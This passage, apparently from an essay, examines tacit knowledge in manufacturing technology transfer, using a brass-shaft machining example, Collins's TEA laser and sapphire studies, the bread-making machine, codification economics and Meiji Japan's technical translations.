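# Tacit knowledge and technology transfer in manufacturing, and how fast AI could turn written instructions into production

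## What lies between a drawing and a working production line

Technology transfer in manufacturing means enabling a plant or organisation to make a product that another already makes. The sender usually hands over documents such as drawings, specifications and operating manuals, and often machines as well. Some factories that had all of these still could not make the product until experienced people came from the original plant or their own staff worked out how by trial and error. The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi popularised the idea in 1958.

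The opposite of tacit knowledge is explicit (or codified) knowledge, which someone has set down in words, numbers, drawings or code that a suitably trained reader can use. A reader without that training can misapply it. For instance, under the American drawing standard, dimensions apply at 20 °C unless the drawing gives another temperature. An inspector who doesn't know this may measure a part still warm from cutting and reject a good one. Know-how, the practical ability to make a process work, combines tacit and explicit knowledge. A machinist may read a cutting speed from a table and then adjust it by ear.

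Economists and engineers have long asked how much know-how can be conveyed in documents. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems learn from a large body of technical writing and, on some accounts, could quickly turn it into physical output.

### From design to steady output

A firm might want twenty thousand slender brass shafts a month, each a few millimetres thick, to turn inside small valves. Several stages separate the designer's drawing from that output, and each has its own paperwork.

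| Stage | Main documents | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing or 3D model, parts list, material and finish specifications | Defining the finished part and what counts as acceptable |
| Process specification | Route sheet, machining plan, control program for the machine | Fixing the order of operations, the machines, tools and speeds |
| Equipment | Drawings of fixtures and tools, machine manuals, acceptance tests | Building the means of production and checking that they work |
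| First output | Inspection report on the first parts, list of deviations | Comparing real parts with the drawing |
| Ramp-up | Yield records, defect logs, change orders, revised work instructions | Finding the causes of loss and making each fix stick |
| Stable production | Control charts, maintenance schedules, training records | Keeping the process where it is |

Armed forces buy the same item from competing suppliers, so the US military has had to settle what a complete set of the design documents in the first row contains. It calls the set a technical data package. The package exists to define the item, and inspectors, logisticians and analysts use it as much as factories do. People outside the trade tend to think it exists for manufacturing the item, a belief that *MIL-STD-31000 Technical Data Packages in Acquisition* (Windham, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's Armaments Center,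 lists as a "common myth". The package is "manufacturing agnostic" as far as possible, because workshops own different machines and a drawing that fixed the method would shut out a supplier with a cheaper one. The exception is a critical process, where the technique itself determines how the item performs, so the package includes a description of the process.

The US Department of Defense's *Technical Data Packages* (2009), an earlier edition of the standard that Windham explains, requires a complete production-level package to define the product well enough for a "competent manufacturer" to duplicate it without more design work and without going back to the original designers. The standard defines a competent manufacturer as one that has already shown it can make similar products at the same state of the art. A package therefore only has to be complete enough for a manufacturer that could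 nearly make the product already. A plant without that prior ability, which economists call absorptive capacity, can have a package that meets the standard and still not know how to begin.

The same standard classes manufacturing instructions, work-flow data and machine code as supplementary data, which may accompany the package but are not an inherent part of it. Much of the written information a new plant would find most useful may therefore never reach it, because nobody ordered it. For designs still in development, the standard provides for limited production by the original design organisation or with its help, so at that level its drafters expected people to supply what the documents left out.

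3D printing leaves less work between design and manufacture, because the printer works from the designer's 3D model. Windham describes a draft revision that would make the model file a formal part of the package. Under that revision, the manufacturer would still prepare the file that drives the printer. In 2024, 3D printing suited only a small percentage of parts.

For everything else, someone at the plant has to write a machining plan, which lists in order the holding methods, tools and cuts that turn raw stock into the part on the drawing. The planner works backwards from the finished shape, checking which surfaces a machine can reach while the part is held in one grip. Each change of grip takes time, and the operator must locate the part again, so the planner groups the cuts into as few set-ups as possible and then picks tools, fixtures and speeds for each. The equipment and the first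 parts come only after this plan is finished.

A plan that has produced one good shaft may still fail on the night shift, with a worn tool and a new delivery of brass, so manufacturers increase production to full volume in steps. *From product development to market introduction* describes how carmakers use pre-series and pilot production, with numerous prototypes, to resolve problems in both product and process. The US Department of Defense's *Manufacturing and Quality Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2025) has contractors demonstrate critical processes first at a low production rate and again at the full rate.

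Ramp-up is the period between a plant's first output and its planned volume and yield. Yield is the share of units started that meet the specification. Writers differ slightly on when ramp-up begins. Terwiesch and Bohn (2001), in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, count from the end of development to full use of capacity. Colledani et al. count from the first item made after a change to the production system until the plant reaches its target rate, and report that a new car model typically takes 20 to 30 weeks to ramp up.

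Small yield losses compound across steps. If each of ten steps spoils 5% of the units that reach it, about 60 of every 100 units started come out good. If half the units fail and are worthless, each good unit costs twice as much as it would with no failures. Bohn and Terwiesch, in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes*, note that low yields can double costs or raise them even further.

Terwiesch and Bohn argue that yields are low at the start because the plant's staff do not yet understand the process. Terwiesch and Xu (2004) add a commercial reason. Makers of semiconductors and disk drives may have less than a year to sell a product, so they start full-scale production before they have mastered the technology. Even careful documents therefore could not include everything learned during a ramp-up, because nobody knew some of it beforehand.

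A transfer to a second plant goes through the same stages from process specification onwards. In practice, the transfer can be hard to separate from the ramp-up, and *An Exploratory Study of International Product Transfer and Production Ramp-Up*, a case study from the hard-disk industry, treats the two together.

### Turning a slender shaft

The machining plan for the brass shaft is a small example of what a drawing leaves the machinist to decide. A lathe spins a bar while a cutting tool travels along it and shaves it down to size. The drawing gives the shaft's length, material, diameter of 4.8 mm and tolerance, for example that the diameter may be off by no more than 0.05 mm. The machinist decides how to grip the bar, how far to let it stick out and which cut to make first. These choices can determine whether the shaft passes inspection, because the tool pushes sideways on the bar and bends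 it away.

For a bar held firmly at one end and pushed at the other, the tip moves by

δ = F·L³ / (3·E·I), with I = π·d⁴/64

F is the sideways force, L is the overhang (the length sticking out of the grip), E is the stiffness of the material, and I measures how strongly a round section of diameter d resists bending. In this example, F is 20 N, roughly the weight of a two-kilogram bag, and E is 100 GPa, about right for brass. With d at 4.8 mm, I is about 26 mm⁴.

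The tip bends about 0.32 mm at 50 mm of overhang, more than six times the tolerance, but only about 0.009 mm at 15 mm, less than a fifth of the tolerance. Because the bar bends away from the tool, it comes out too thick on every side, which doubles the error on the diameter. That error is about 0.64 mm at 50 mm of overhang and 0.017 mm at 15 mm, which is still well within tolerance.

These figures are illustrative. Real cutting force depends on the depth of the cut, the feed and the shape of the tool, and it drops as the bar gives way. No grip is perfectly rigid. The formula also leaves out chatter, a vibration against the tool that can ruin a surface even where the steady bending is small.

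Few machinists would bother with the calculation. Karvonen, in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, draws on his own time in prototype machine shops to discuss a very similar brass part, 3/16 inch (4.8 mm) thick and over ten times as long. (He used it to test AI models, whose results come later.) The shop rule he cites is that a part longer than three times its diameter needs special attention. Rearranging the formula shows why such a rule works:

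δ = [64·F / (3·π·E·d)] · (L/d)³

For a given bar and force, the bending increases with the cube of the ratio of length to diameter. Three diameters of this shaft is 14.4 mm, almost exactly the safe overhang above. Bending alone would use up the whole tolerance at about 21 mm, or four and a half diameters. The rule of thumb is roughly the beam formula with a safety margin, and a person can apply it without ever having seen the formula.

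The solution is less obvious. Karvonen would start with a bar much thicker than needed, 3/4 inch across, and cut it to the final 3/16 inch in a single deep pass. The tool then always cuts next to thick metal, and nothing pushes on the finished thin length beyond it. The textbook solution is a tailstock, a support that presses a point into the free end of the bar, but Karvonen objects that a part this thin has little area to press on and that the pressure can bow the soft brass. His method contradicts the usual advice to take several light cuts, and he describes it as a common technique that mentors teach.

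The formula supports what looks like a pure trick of the trade. Resistance to bending rises with the fourth power of diameter, so a bar four times as thick bends 1/256 as much under the same push. Even if the deep cut pushed ten times as hard, the end of a 50 mm overhang would move only about 0.012 mm.

A machinist knows this from experience and an engineer can derive it, but it is seldom written down. Karvonen thinks this is because recording every consideration behind every set-up would take too long and teaching a newcomer beside the machine is quicker, not because anyone is guarding secrets. That is one practitioner's opinion, but his own article supports it. He explains the mentor's technique in only a few sentences, which shows that knowledge can be missing from a manual even when it could be written down.

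The engineer's formula helps only someone who already suspects that bending is the problem, and a beginner working from a drawing with correct dimensions has no particular reason to suspect it.

### Four explanations of a failed transfer

If the firm sends its complete shaft package to a plant abroad and half the shafts made there are still scrap after three months, the cause could be any of several faults that need different repairs. The natural diagnosis, that the plant lacks tacit knowledge, does not distinguish between them.

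The missing knowledge may be impossible to write down. For example, experienced machinists may hear chatter coming just before it marks the metal and reduce the feed, yet be unable to describe what they hear. If so, a longer manual will not help, and new staff need time beside someone who has the skill. But a vibration sensor might pick up the same warning, so claims that knowledge cannot be recorded need care. Some kinds of tacit knowledge are also much easier to put into words than others.

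The missing knowledge may merely be unwritten. For example, everyone at the first plant uses the oversized bar, so nobody thought to put it in the plan. An engineer who knew what to ask could write down such details in an afternoon.

Sometimes nobody has the needed knowledge yet. For example, the new plant might buy brass from another mill and find that it cuts differently, and even the first plant's best machinist might not know why. There is then no answer to pass on, in writing or in person, so somebody has to run experiments. In Terwiesch and Bohn's model of ramp-up, those experiments use machine time that could have gone into production.

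The fourth possibility is that production fails for reasons other than missing knowledge. The Department of Defense guide organises much of its advice around the "5 Ms": manpower, machines, materials, methods and measurement. Know-how in the ordinary sense falls mostly under methods. A plant's staff can understand the process perfectly and still fail because the lathe's bearings are worn, the tools arrive late or the owner will not pay for enough inspectors. Documents that exist but were never sent across the border also belong here, since the fault lies in the contract and sending them would fix it.

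These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. The most common evidence in the case histories is that production failed, experienced people arrived, and production then worked. The visitors may have brought knowledge that can't be written down, but they may equally have said aloud what the manual omitted. They may also have solved a problem nobody yet understood, since experienced people tend to be better at finding the cause of a new fault, or a senior visitor may have got worn bearings replaced. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the visitors did and whether they could have done it by letter.

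## The kinds of knowledge that documents leave out

"We can know more than we can tell", Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). The management scholar Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, later took the line as a starting point for a theory of how companies learn. Polanyi's best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is the cyclist. A rider who begins to fall steers towards the side of the fall, and can hold a lean of angle θ at speed v by following a curve of radius r, where

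tan θ = v² / (g·r)

and g is the strength of gravity. At half the speed, the same lean calls for a curve four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and Polanyi thought that learning it would not help them. Nobody can work out the curve while falling, and the rule leaves out other things that affect balance. The shop rule for slender shafts is more useful because a machinist can check it before switching on the lathe.

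In the 1940s, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing how" from "knowing that." Knowing that brass is softer than steel is knowing a fact, whereas knowing how to turn brass on a lathe is an ability, which people show by doing it. Ryle was arguing against the view that skilled people first consult a rule and then apply it. Consulting a rule also takes skill, since a person can pick the wrong rule for the job. If that skill required consulting a second rule, the second would require a third, and so on without end, so at some point a person must be able to act without consulting a rule.

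No manual can contain complete instructions for its own use. The sociologist Harry Collins makes the same point about algebra. A pupil can memorise the rule "change side, change sign", but to apply it must already know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and that it may stand for a different number in the next problem. Nobody lists such things, and even a list of every past use of x would not settle how to interpret it in a new problem.

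Ryle's argument shows that readers need some ability of their own, but not how much they need or how hard it is to acquire. For a factory, both depend on why the knowledge was not written down.

### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what prevents people from writing it down. He calls them relational (or weak), somatic (or medium) and collective (or strong).

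Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because somebody is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. The oversized brass bar missing from the machining plan is an example. People can write such knowledge down, though Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, adds that they can do so only "a bit at a time". Each item is easy to record, but the list of things a newcomer might not know has no obvious end.

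Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the way human bodies and brains work. A welder keeps the torch a constant few millimetres from the metal while feeding in a rod with the other hand, but can't say which muscles do what. In principle, researchers could measure the movements and engineers could build a machine to reproduce them, which Collins counts as making the knowledge explicit. But reading a description of the movements would not make someone a welder. Collins attributes this to the limits of human bodies, not to anything mysterious about the knowledge. His example is cycling on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong. A bicycle would topple about two and a half times as slowly there, so a quick rider might just manage to follow Polanyi's rule for balancing.

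Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by living or working among its members. Collins's example is a master baker's judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. In a factory, an inspector must decide whether a faint tool mark on a shaft matters to a particular customer, and the answer may differ between industries or change after a complaint. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee".

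Most skilled jobs involve all three kinds of knowledge, which is one reason people confuse them. A welder's steady hand is somatic knowledge, but deciding that a weld good enough for a garden gate is not good enough for a boiler is partly collective.

In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) objects that relational knowledge is hardly tacit. By this reasoning, the machinist who can explain the oversized bar has explicit knowledge that the plant abroad simply lacks. That is a reasonable objection to the word "tacit", but Collins points out in his reply to reviewers that all three kinds of knowledge look the same to the person who lacks them until somebody states what is missing.

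### Five things a visitor can pick up

An earlier, more detailed list is more useful for diagnosing a failed transfer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) lists what a scientist who can't get an experiment to work might gain by visiting one who can. This table uses his terms, with examples that apply them to the shaft plant.

| Collins's term | Why the recipient lacks it | Example |
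|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The holder keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | The sending plant leaves its cutting-fluid recipe out of the package |
| Mismatched salience | The holder doesn't realise it needs saying, and the recipient doesn't know to ask | The new plant asks about cutting speeds and never about the size of the bar |
| Ostensive knowledge | Words and pictures can't convey it, but pointing, showing or touching can | How a sharp tool feels when it catches on a thumbnail |
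| Unrecognized knowledge | The holder does it without knowing that it matters | Operators leave the brass beside the lathe overnight, which brings it to workshop temperature |
| Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge | The holder doesn't know how they do it, as with speaking grammatically | A machinist hears chatter coming |

Unrecognized knowledge is hard to study. During a visit, one person can copy another's habit without either noticing that something important was passed on. Interviews afterwards will not reveal it, so even an honest account of what a visiting expert contributed may leave it out.

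Collins describes several ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. Through personal contact, people learn what was concealed, mismatched or hard to describe. Further research can explain why an unrecognized habit works, and people can then pass it on in writing. Skills that nobody can yet put into words may spread from person to person until most people in a field have them. Engineers can also build the procedure into "turnkey" equipment, so users no longer need the skill.

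### The TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, soon known as the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. At that pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of energising the gas evenly. The laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

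Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to copy the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, searched research grant applications and looked for articles citing the original papers, but found no more. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Success was easy to judge because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

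Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, but none had succeeded. Two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one also failed. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. A single visit was often not enough. In his later book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins adds that scientists could not tell whether they had learned how to build the laser until they tried.

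In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the clearest example of what the documents lacked. The laser uses a large, heavy capacitor to store the charge for each pulse. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the upper electrode. People with only a circuit diagram put it on the bench, as anyone would, and connected it with a longer lead, and the laser didn't work.

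A circuit diagram shows which parts are connected but not how far apart they are. The distance mattered because every wire has inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current and increases roughly in line with the wire's length. When a capacitor C discharges through an inductance L, the first surge lasts about

t = π·√(L·C)

A wire has very roughly one microhenry of inductance per metre. With a 20-nanofarad capacitor, a 10 cm lead gives a pulse of about 0.14 microseconds, and a one-metre lead gives about 0.44. These figures are illustrative and ignore the rest of the circuit, but they show how the longer lead needed to reach a capacitor on the bench could triple the length of a pulse that had to end before an arc formed.

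A visitor could copy the metal frame without knowing what it was for. The source laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers either. Someone at the Canadian laboratory realised, from experience, that another group's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which people then thought unimportant. A developer of the more advanced version told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Some of the missing knowledge was therefore unknown to everyone, and visitors could learn only an arrangement that worked.

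Builders also did not know which details were unimportant. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

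Scientists sometimes withheld information deliberately. Those who feared competition would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing, and one told Collins that he always told the truth but "not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves that its authors did the work but never enables anyone else to do it.

The early articles were written mainly to claim credit for the discovery, which weakens the evidence against written instructions. A later article was far more detailed, with scale drawings, instructions for making a special tool and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins published, an American university group was trying to build a laser from it, and he did not yet know whether the group would succeed. The group had begun by telephoning the article's authors to check the tolerances. Collins accepts that somebody might build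 the laser from published articles alone, but he found that nobody he interviewed had done so.

### The Q of sapphire

The sapphire case gives a closer view of what a visitor brings. Sapphire looked promising for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors because a piece of it, once struck, rings for a very long time. Physicists express this as a quality factor, Q. If the crystal rings at frequency f and the vibration takes a time τ to fall to 37% of its starting size, then

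Q = π·f·τ

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported values of up to 400 million in sapphire. At about 40,000 vibrations a second, that means a τ of about 53 minutes. No Western laboratory repeated the result for about twenty years, until the summer of 1999. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried, but no Western measurement had exceeded about 50 million, which corresponds to a τ of under seven minutes.

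Q is hard to measure because anything touching the crystal drains its energy. The experimenters hang the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber. Friction at the thread or the clamp makes the measured Q too low, and almost no mistake makes it too high.

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. After he left, the group spent three weeks trying 20 arrangements of thread and clamp on a crystal he had given them, but measured no more than 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and found the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, the group measured more than 100 million. A Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford on an American-grown crystal with no Russian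 present, so the success did not depend on special Russian sapphire.

Collins watched some of the Glasgow work and lists what the group learned. The Russian used a much shorter thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He pumped the chamber down for only half as long between trials, accepting a worse vacuum until the final measurement. He replaced their steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk, and he kept adjusting the clamp by tiny amounts for days after the Glasgow group would have accepted the reading.

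The thread also needed a thin film of grease where it touched the crystal, because too little made the thread stick and slip and too much let the crystal wobble. One method was to hang the crystal first from a thicker thread greased with lard, then from the fine thread, placed in the track of grease left behind. The other was to run the fine thread over the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Only some people had suitable skin, and the laboratory notebook came to record whose grease was on which thread.

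Some of this was already in print. Braginsky and his colleagues had published a book in English in 1985 that recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, at the points of contact. It also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing for a schematic. The book did not convey how much grease to use, how much care to take with the clamp, or that the drawing was literal.

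Collins classes the thread length and the pumping time as concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, and the care over clamping as ostensive knowledge. He classes the choice of thread and the greasing as a mix of mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. He finds no uncognized knowledge in the exchange, because both groups already shared what he calls the language of science.

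He also attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War kept the groups apart, some Western physicists doubted the result, and the Russians let people think they might have special crystals developed for the military. The visits built trust as much as they taught technique. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists believed the Russian figures, even though they had not seen a high reading there, and they kept going through months of failure. Engineers at a plant may give up before making the mistakes they need to learn from if they aren't sure the process works anywhere.

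Scientists could put part of that encouragement in writing. Collins suggests that they publish how many attempts their first success took and how many a new sample takes now, so that others know how long to persist. The visits may not have been strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire.

Both studies come from laboratories, which limits what they can show about factories. The physicists needed one laser to fire or one crystal to ring, whereas the shaft plant needs twenty thousand good parts a month from whoever is on shift. The cases therefore provide no evidence about yield or cost at volume. The physicists worked from articles, reports and a specialist book. A factory that receives process sheets and machine programs starts with more, so the laboratory cases may exaggerate how much its documents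 omit. But the physicists already worked on similar problems, and many plants are less well prepared. Collins himself calls the TEA laser unusually suitable for his argument, because the field was so new that scientists had learned little of its craft in training.

### The baker and the bread-making machine

The third case is from *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), in which Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi describe how the Japanese firm Matsushita developed a home bread-making machine. The first prototype made poor bread, and a master baker could not tell the engineers what they were doing wrong. A member of the team apprenticed herself to him and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The engineers changed the machine to do the same, and the bread improved. In Nonaka and Takeuchi's account, the apprentice learned the baker's skill by example, and the team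 then made it explicit in the machine and its manual.

Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, doubts that the twist explains the improvement. He points out that the taste of bread depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, but not on kneading. The team made many other changes during development, and one of them may have solved the problem. He concedes that watching the baker may well have helped if the kneading was the problem.

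Gourlay's larger objection is that the engineers did not need to capture the baker's skill. They redesigned the task until a machine could do it, much as inventors achieved flight without copying birds. He draws on a distinction that Collins made with Martin Kusch between "mimeomorphic" actions, which people can carry out the same way every time and a machine can copy, and "polimorphic" actions, which have to vary with the social situation. Bread-making involves both, and British bakeries were already kneading large batches by machine in the 1940s.

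Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the original account by making bread with and without a machine and comparing the actions involved. They conclude that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. The rest is left to people the baker did not need. Someone at home, for instance, must buy suitable flour and decide whether the loaf is fit to eat. Collins and Ribeiro call the machine a "social prosthesis", a device that works because the people around it make up for what it lacks.

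Everyone in this dispute accepts that the machine makes bread, but they disagree about whether it contains the skill of making it. The answer matters to any factory that imports equipment. If the machine contains the skill, the buyer gets the skill too. If Collins and Ribeiro are right, the machine works only where people can supply what it lacks, and a plant without such people will have problems from the first day. Their argument also implies that a firm can sometimes avoid transferring a skill by changing the process so that nobody needs it.

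### What remains once somebody finds the variable

Much of what visitors learned in these cases now looks easy to write down, such as keeping the capacitor lead short, hanging the crystal on a short silk thread with a trace of grease, and twisting the dough. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that tacit knowledge is little more than variables nobody has found yet, and that better instruments and more patient engineers would steadily get rid of it. Collins concedes much of this. His 2001 paper describes how unrecognized knowledge becomes recognized as a science develops, and he later wrote that much of what the laser builders knew was relational.

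The sceptic's evidence is biased, though, because know-how can become a published example only after somebody has put it into words. We can therefore learn little from these examples about what share of all know-how people could write down. Finding the variable also takes time. In 1971, a builder with a capacitor on the bench had no written instructions about the lead, and knowing that someone would eventually be able to write them would not have helped the builder.

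Collins's main answer is that collective knowledge does not become explicit in this way. Someone can measure a missing variable such as lead length and print its value. But a judgement about what is acceptable depends on what a group currently expects, which can change, and a rule that recorded the judgement would need further rules about when to apply it, as Ryle argued. Taber isn't persuaded. He argues that if people can detect the cues to what is appropriate, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins does not claim to have ruled this out. He says that some genius might explain social life tomorrow, but that steady progress from present knowledge will not produce such an explanation.

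Neither settles the question, and there is little evidence about factories. Collective knowledge is the strongest candidate for knowledge that nobody can write down, but none of the three cases shows a transfer failing for lack of it. The Glasgow and Moscow physicists already had enough in common, and bread machine owners already know what a decent loaf is. Two plants in the same trade probably also share most of the collective knowledge they need.

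The risk is greater when a plant enters a new trade. Inspectors who have spent years on garden taps may pass shafts that a maker of medical valves would reject, even when both work from the same drawing. The sending firm can supply samples of acceptable and unacceptable shafts, but these will cover only the defects somebody thought to include.

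## When know-how gets written down, and what written knowledge can achieve

Assembling a set of sample shafts takes an inspector time, and writing a manual that covers every working habit at the first plant would take far longer. The sending firm may decide that the work isn't worth it. If most gaps in technical documents exist for this reason, how much know-how firms write down depends largely on how much work the writing takes and how many people will use it.

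In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) argue that other writers call almost anything people have not written down "tacit knowledge". They think most of this knowledge could be codified, but stays unwritten because codifying it would cost more than it would bring in. The same knowledge may therefore be tacit in one decade and in a handbook the next, if codifying it becomes worthwhile.

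They add that some knowledge only looks tacit. A group may have learned its procedures from a text so thoroughly that nobody opens it any more. A visitor who watches machinists check a bar against the three-diameter rule from memory could easily mistake the rule for tacit knowledge.

Economists have a professional reason to like this position. *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, a review of the debate, quotes Ancori and colleagues (2000) as saying that once codification has reduced knowledge to information, economists can analyse it with "the standard tools of economics". Information costs money to produce and copy, and a firm can compare those costs with the cost of sending people.

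### When a manual pays for itself

Suppose the shaft firm plans several plants abroad. A full manual costs $400,000 to write, and each new plant spends $50,000 on absorbing it. Sending experienced machinists instead costs $150,000 per plant. The number of plants at which the two methods cost the same is

N = W / (E − A) = 400,000 / (150,000 − 50,000) = 4

W is the cost of writing the manual, E is the cost of sending experts to one plant, and A is the cost of learning from the manual at one plant. A firm should send experts if it expects to open two plants and write the manual if it expects to open ten.

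This assumes that the process stays the same. If process changes force a complete rewrite of the manual after every second transfer, each pair of transfers costs $500,000 with the manual and $300,000 with experts, so the manual never saves money.

| Plants opened | Experts | Manual, process unchanged | Manual, rewritten after every second plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
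| 4 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 8 | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 12 | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

To save money, a manual has to last for more than four transfers before it needs replacing. Firms can often revise a manual instead of writing a new one. If each revision costs $100,000 instead of $400,000, the manual costs the same as using experts after six plants and $100,000 less after eight. AI tools might also make manuals cheaper to write, which would have a similar effect.

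The figures are invented, but they suggest that good documents are most likely for settled processes that many plants use. They also leave out how the costs and savings are divided between plants. Engineers at the first plant would have to write the manual, while the savings would go to the plants abroad. If the firm judges each plant on its own budget, the first plant might never write a manual that would benefit the firm as a whole.

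### The remainder

Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that this treats codification too much like copying. Their first objection is that Cowan and colleagues fail to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill and competence (know-how), a distinction close to Ryle's between knowing that and knowing how.

Johnson and colleagues also argue that knowledge usually loses some of its original characteristics when it is codified, and that most useful knowledge combines tacit and codified knowledge. The machinist who adjusts the cutting speed by ear could write "slow down when the pitch rises", but a reader would still not know which rise in pitch matters or how much to slow down.

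Finally, they reject what they see as an assumption that codification is always progress. A written procedure can do harm if people follow it when they should depart from it. If the manual gives one speed for brass, a new operator may use it even on a harder batch and never learn to judge the speed by sound.

To include the second objection in the break-even example, suppose every plant that gets the manual also needs a short visit from a machinist, costing $60,000. The manual now saves only $40,000 per plant, so the firm breaks even at ten plants instead of four. If the visit costs $100,000 or more, the manual never pays for itself, however many plants the firm opens and however stable the process.

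The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Cowan and colleagues can accept that codification leaves something out and count the omission as a cost, but their case then depends on the omission being small. Both papers argue about concepts, and neither measures the omission in a factory. A firm would also have trouble measuring it, because the gaps in a manual show up only when somebody tries to use it.

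### Secrecy

A firm may also choose not to write down its know-how because a competitor could use it, even when the know-how would fit on one page.

Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that the manual reaches a competitor, who would then take $10 million of business. The expected loss is $500,000, more than the manual cost to write. Adding this to the writing cost raises the break-even point from four plants to nine. Sending a machinist also carries some risk, because a competitor can hire him, but copying what he knows takes longer than copying a manual.

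Patents are supposed to encourage disclosure by giving inventors legal protection in return for a published description, but a firm that doubts the protection can keep its process secret. A plant that lacks the know-how can't easily tell whether the other side is hiding it or can't explain it, and the laser builders Collins studied encountered both. Theft can overcome secrecy, but it can't supply a skill that no document contains.

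### Technical books in Meiji Japan

The strongest evidence for what written knowledge can achieve comes from Japan. In 1868 a new government took power there in the name of the Emperor Meiji and made absorbing Western knowledge a central aim. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japanese exports until 1883. Their share then rose steeply until 1896 and stayed at around 60% until the Second World War. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) ask why this happened in Japan and nowhere else outside the West, and why it happened so late, given that Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and the government had carried out many of its main reforms by 1875.

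They answer that Japanese entrepreneurs could not read about how to run a modern factory until the 1880s. They collected library catalogue records for 33 languages and counted books on applied science, industry, technology, commerce and agriculture. They left out theoretical science, and also medicine, because it did not directly benefit firms. In 1870, 84% of the technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, while 71 books were in Arabic.

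The counts are approximate. Juhász and colleagues could not search the British Library's catalogue after a cyberattack in 2023, so they used the Library of Congress for English titles and probably undercounted them. The counts also don't measure how many people read each title. But the differences between languages are so large that better catalogues probably wouldn't reverse them.

Japan began with few technical books and caught up within about two decades. Its national library holds 706 technical books published in Japanese by 1880 and 2,823 published by 1890. By 1890, there were more technical books in Japanese than there had been in any European language except English and French in 1870.

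Translators first had to create Japanese words for the railway, the steam engine and the telegraph, because a book full of foreign terms spelled out by sound would have taught its readers little. In 1866 the government translator Fukuzawa Yukichi made a word for the telegraph, *denshin*, from the Chinese characters for "electric" and "message", which educated readers knew. Different translators also had to use the same word for the same thing, so the government produced a small dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one in 1871. Before the 1860s, Japanese gained about 100 new words a year. The rate passed 1,000 a year after the larger dictionary came out.

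The lack of a dictionary slowed the founding of Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, in Kagoshima. A local lord owned an English book on the industry, but his adviser read Dutch and not English. Translating the book into Dutch took a year, and the mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the adviser was appointed.

The government also paid for much of the translation. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the people they could identify who translated a technical book between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. A private translator could not stop others from paraphrasing his work and selling it. Japan faced the shaft firm's budget problem on a national scale, because the books were worth far more to the country than to anyone who might have paid to translate them.

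#### Measuring which industries had most to read

Books and exports could have risen together without one causing the other, so Juhász and colleagues compared industries. If the books helped, the industries with the most to learn from them should have grown fastest.

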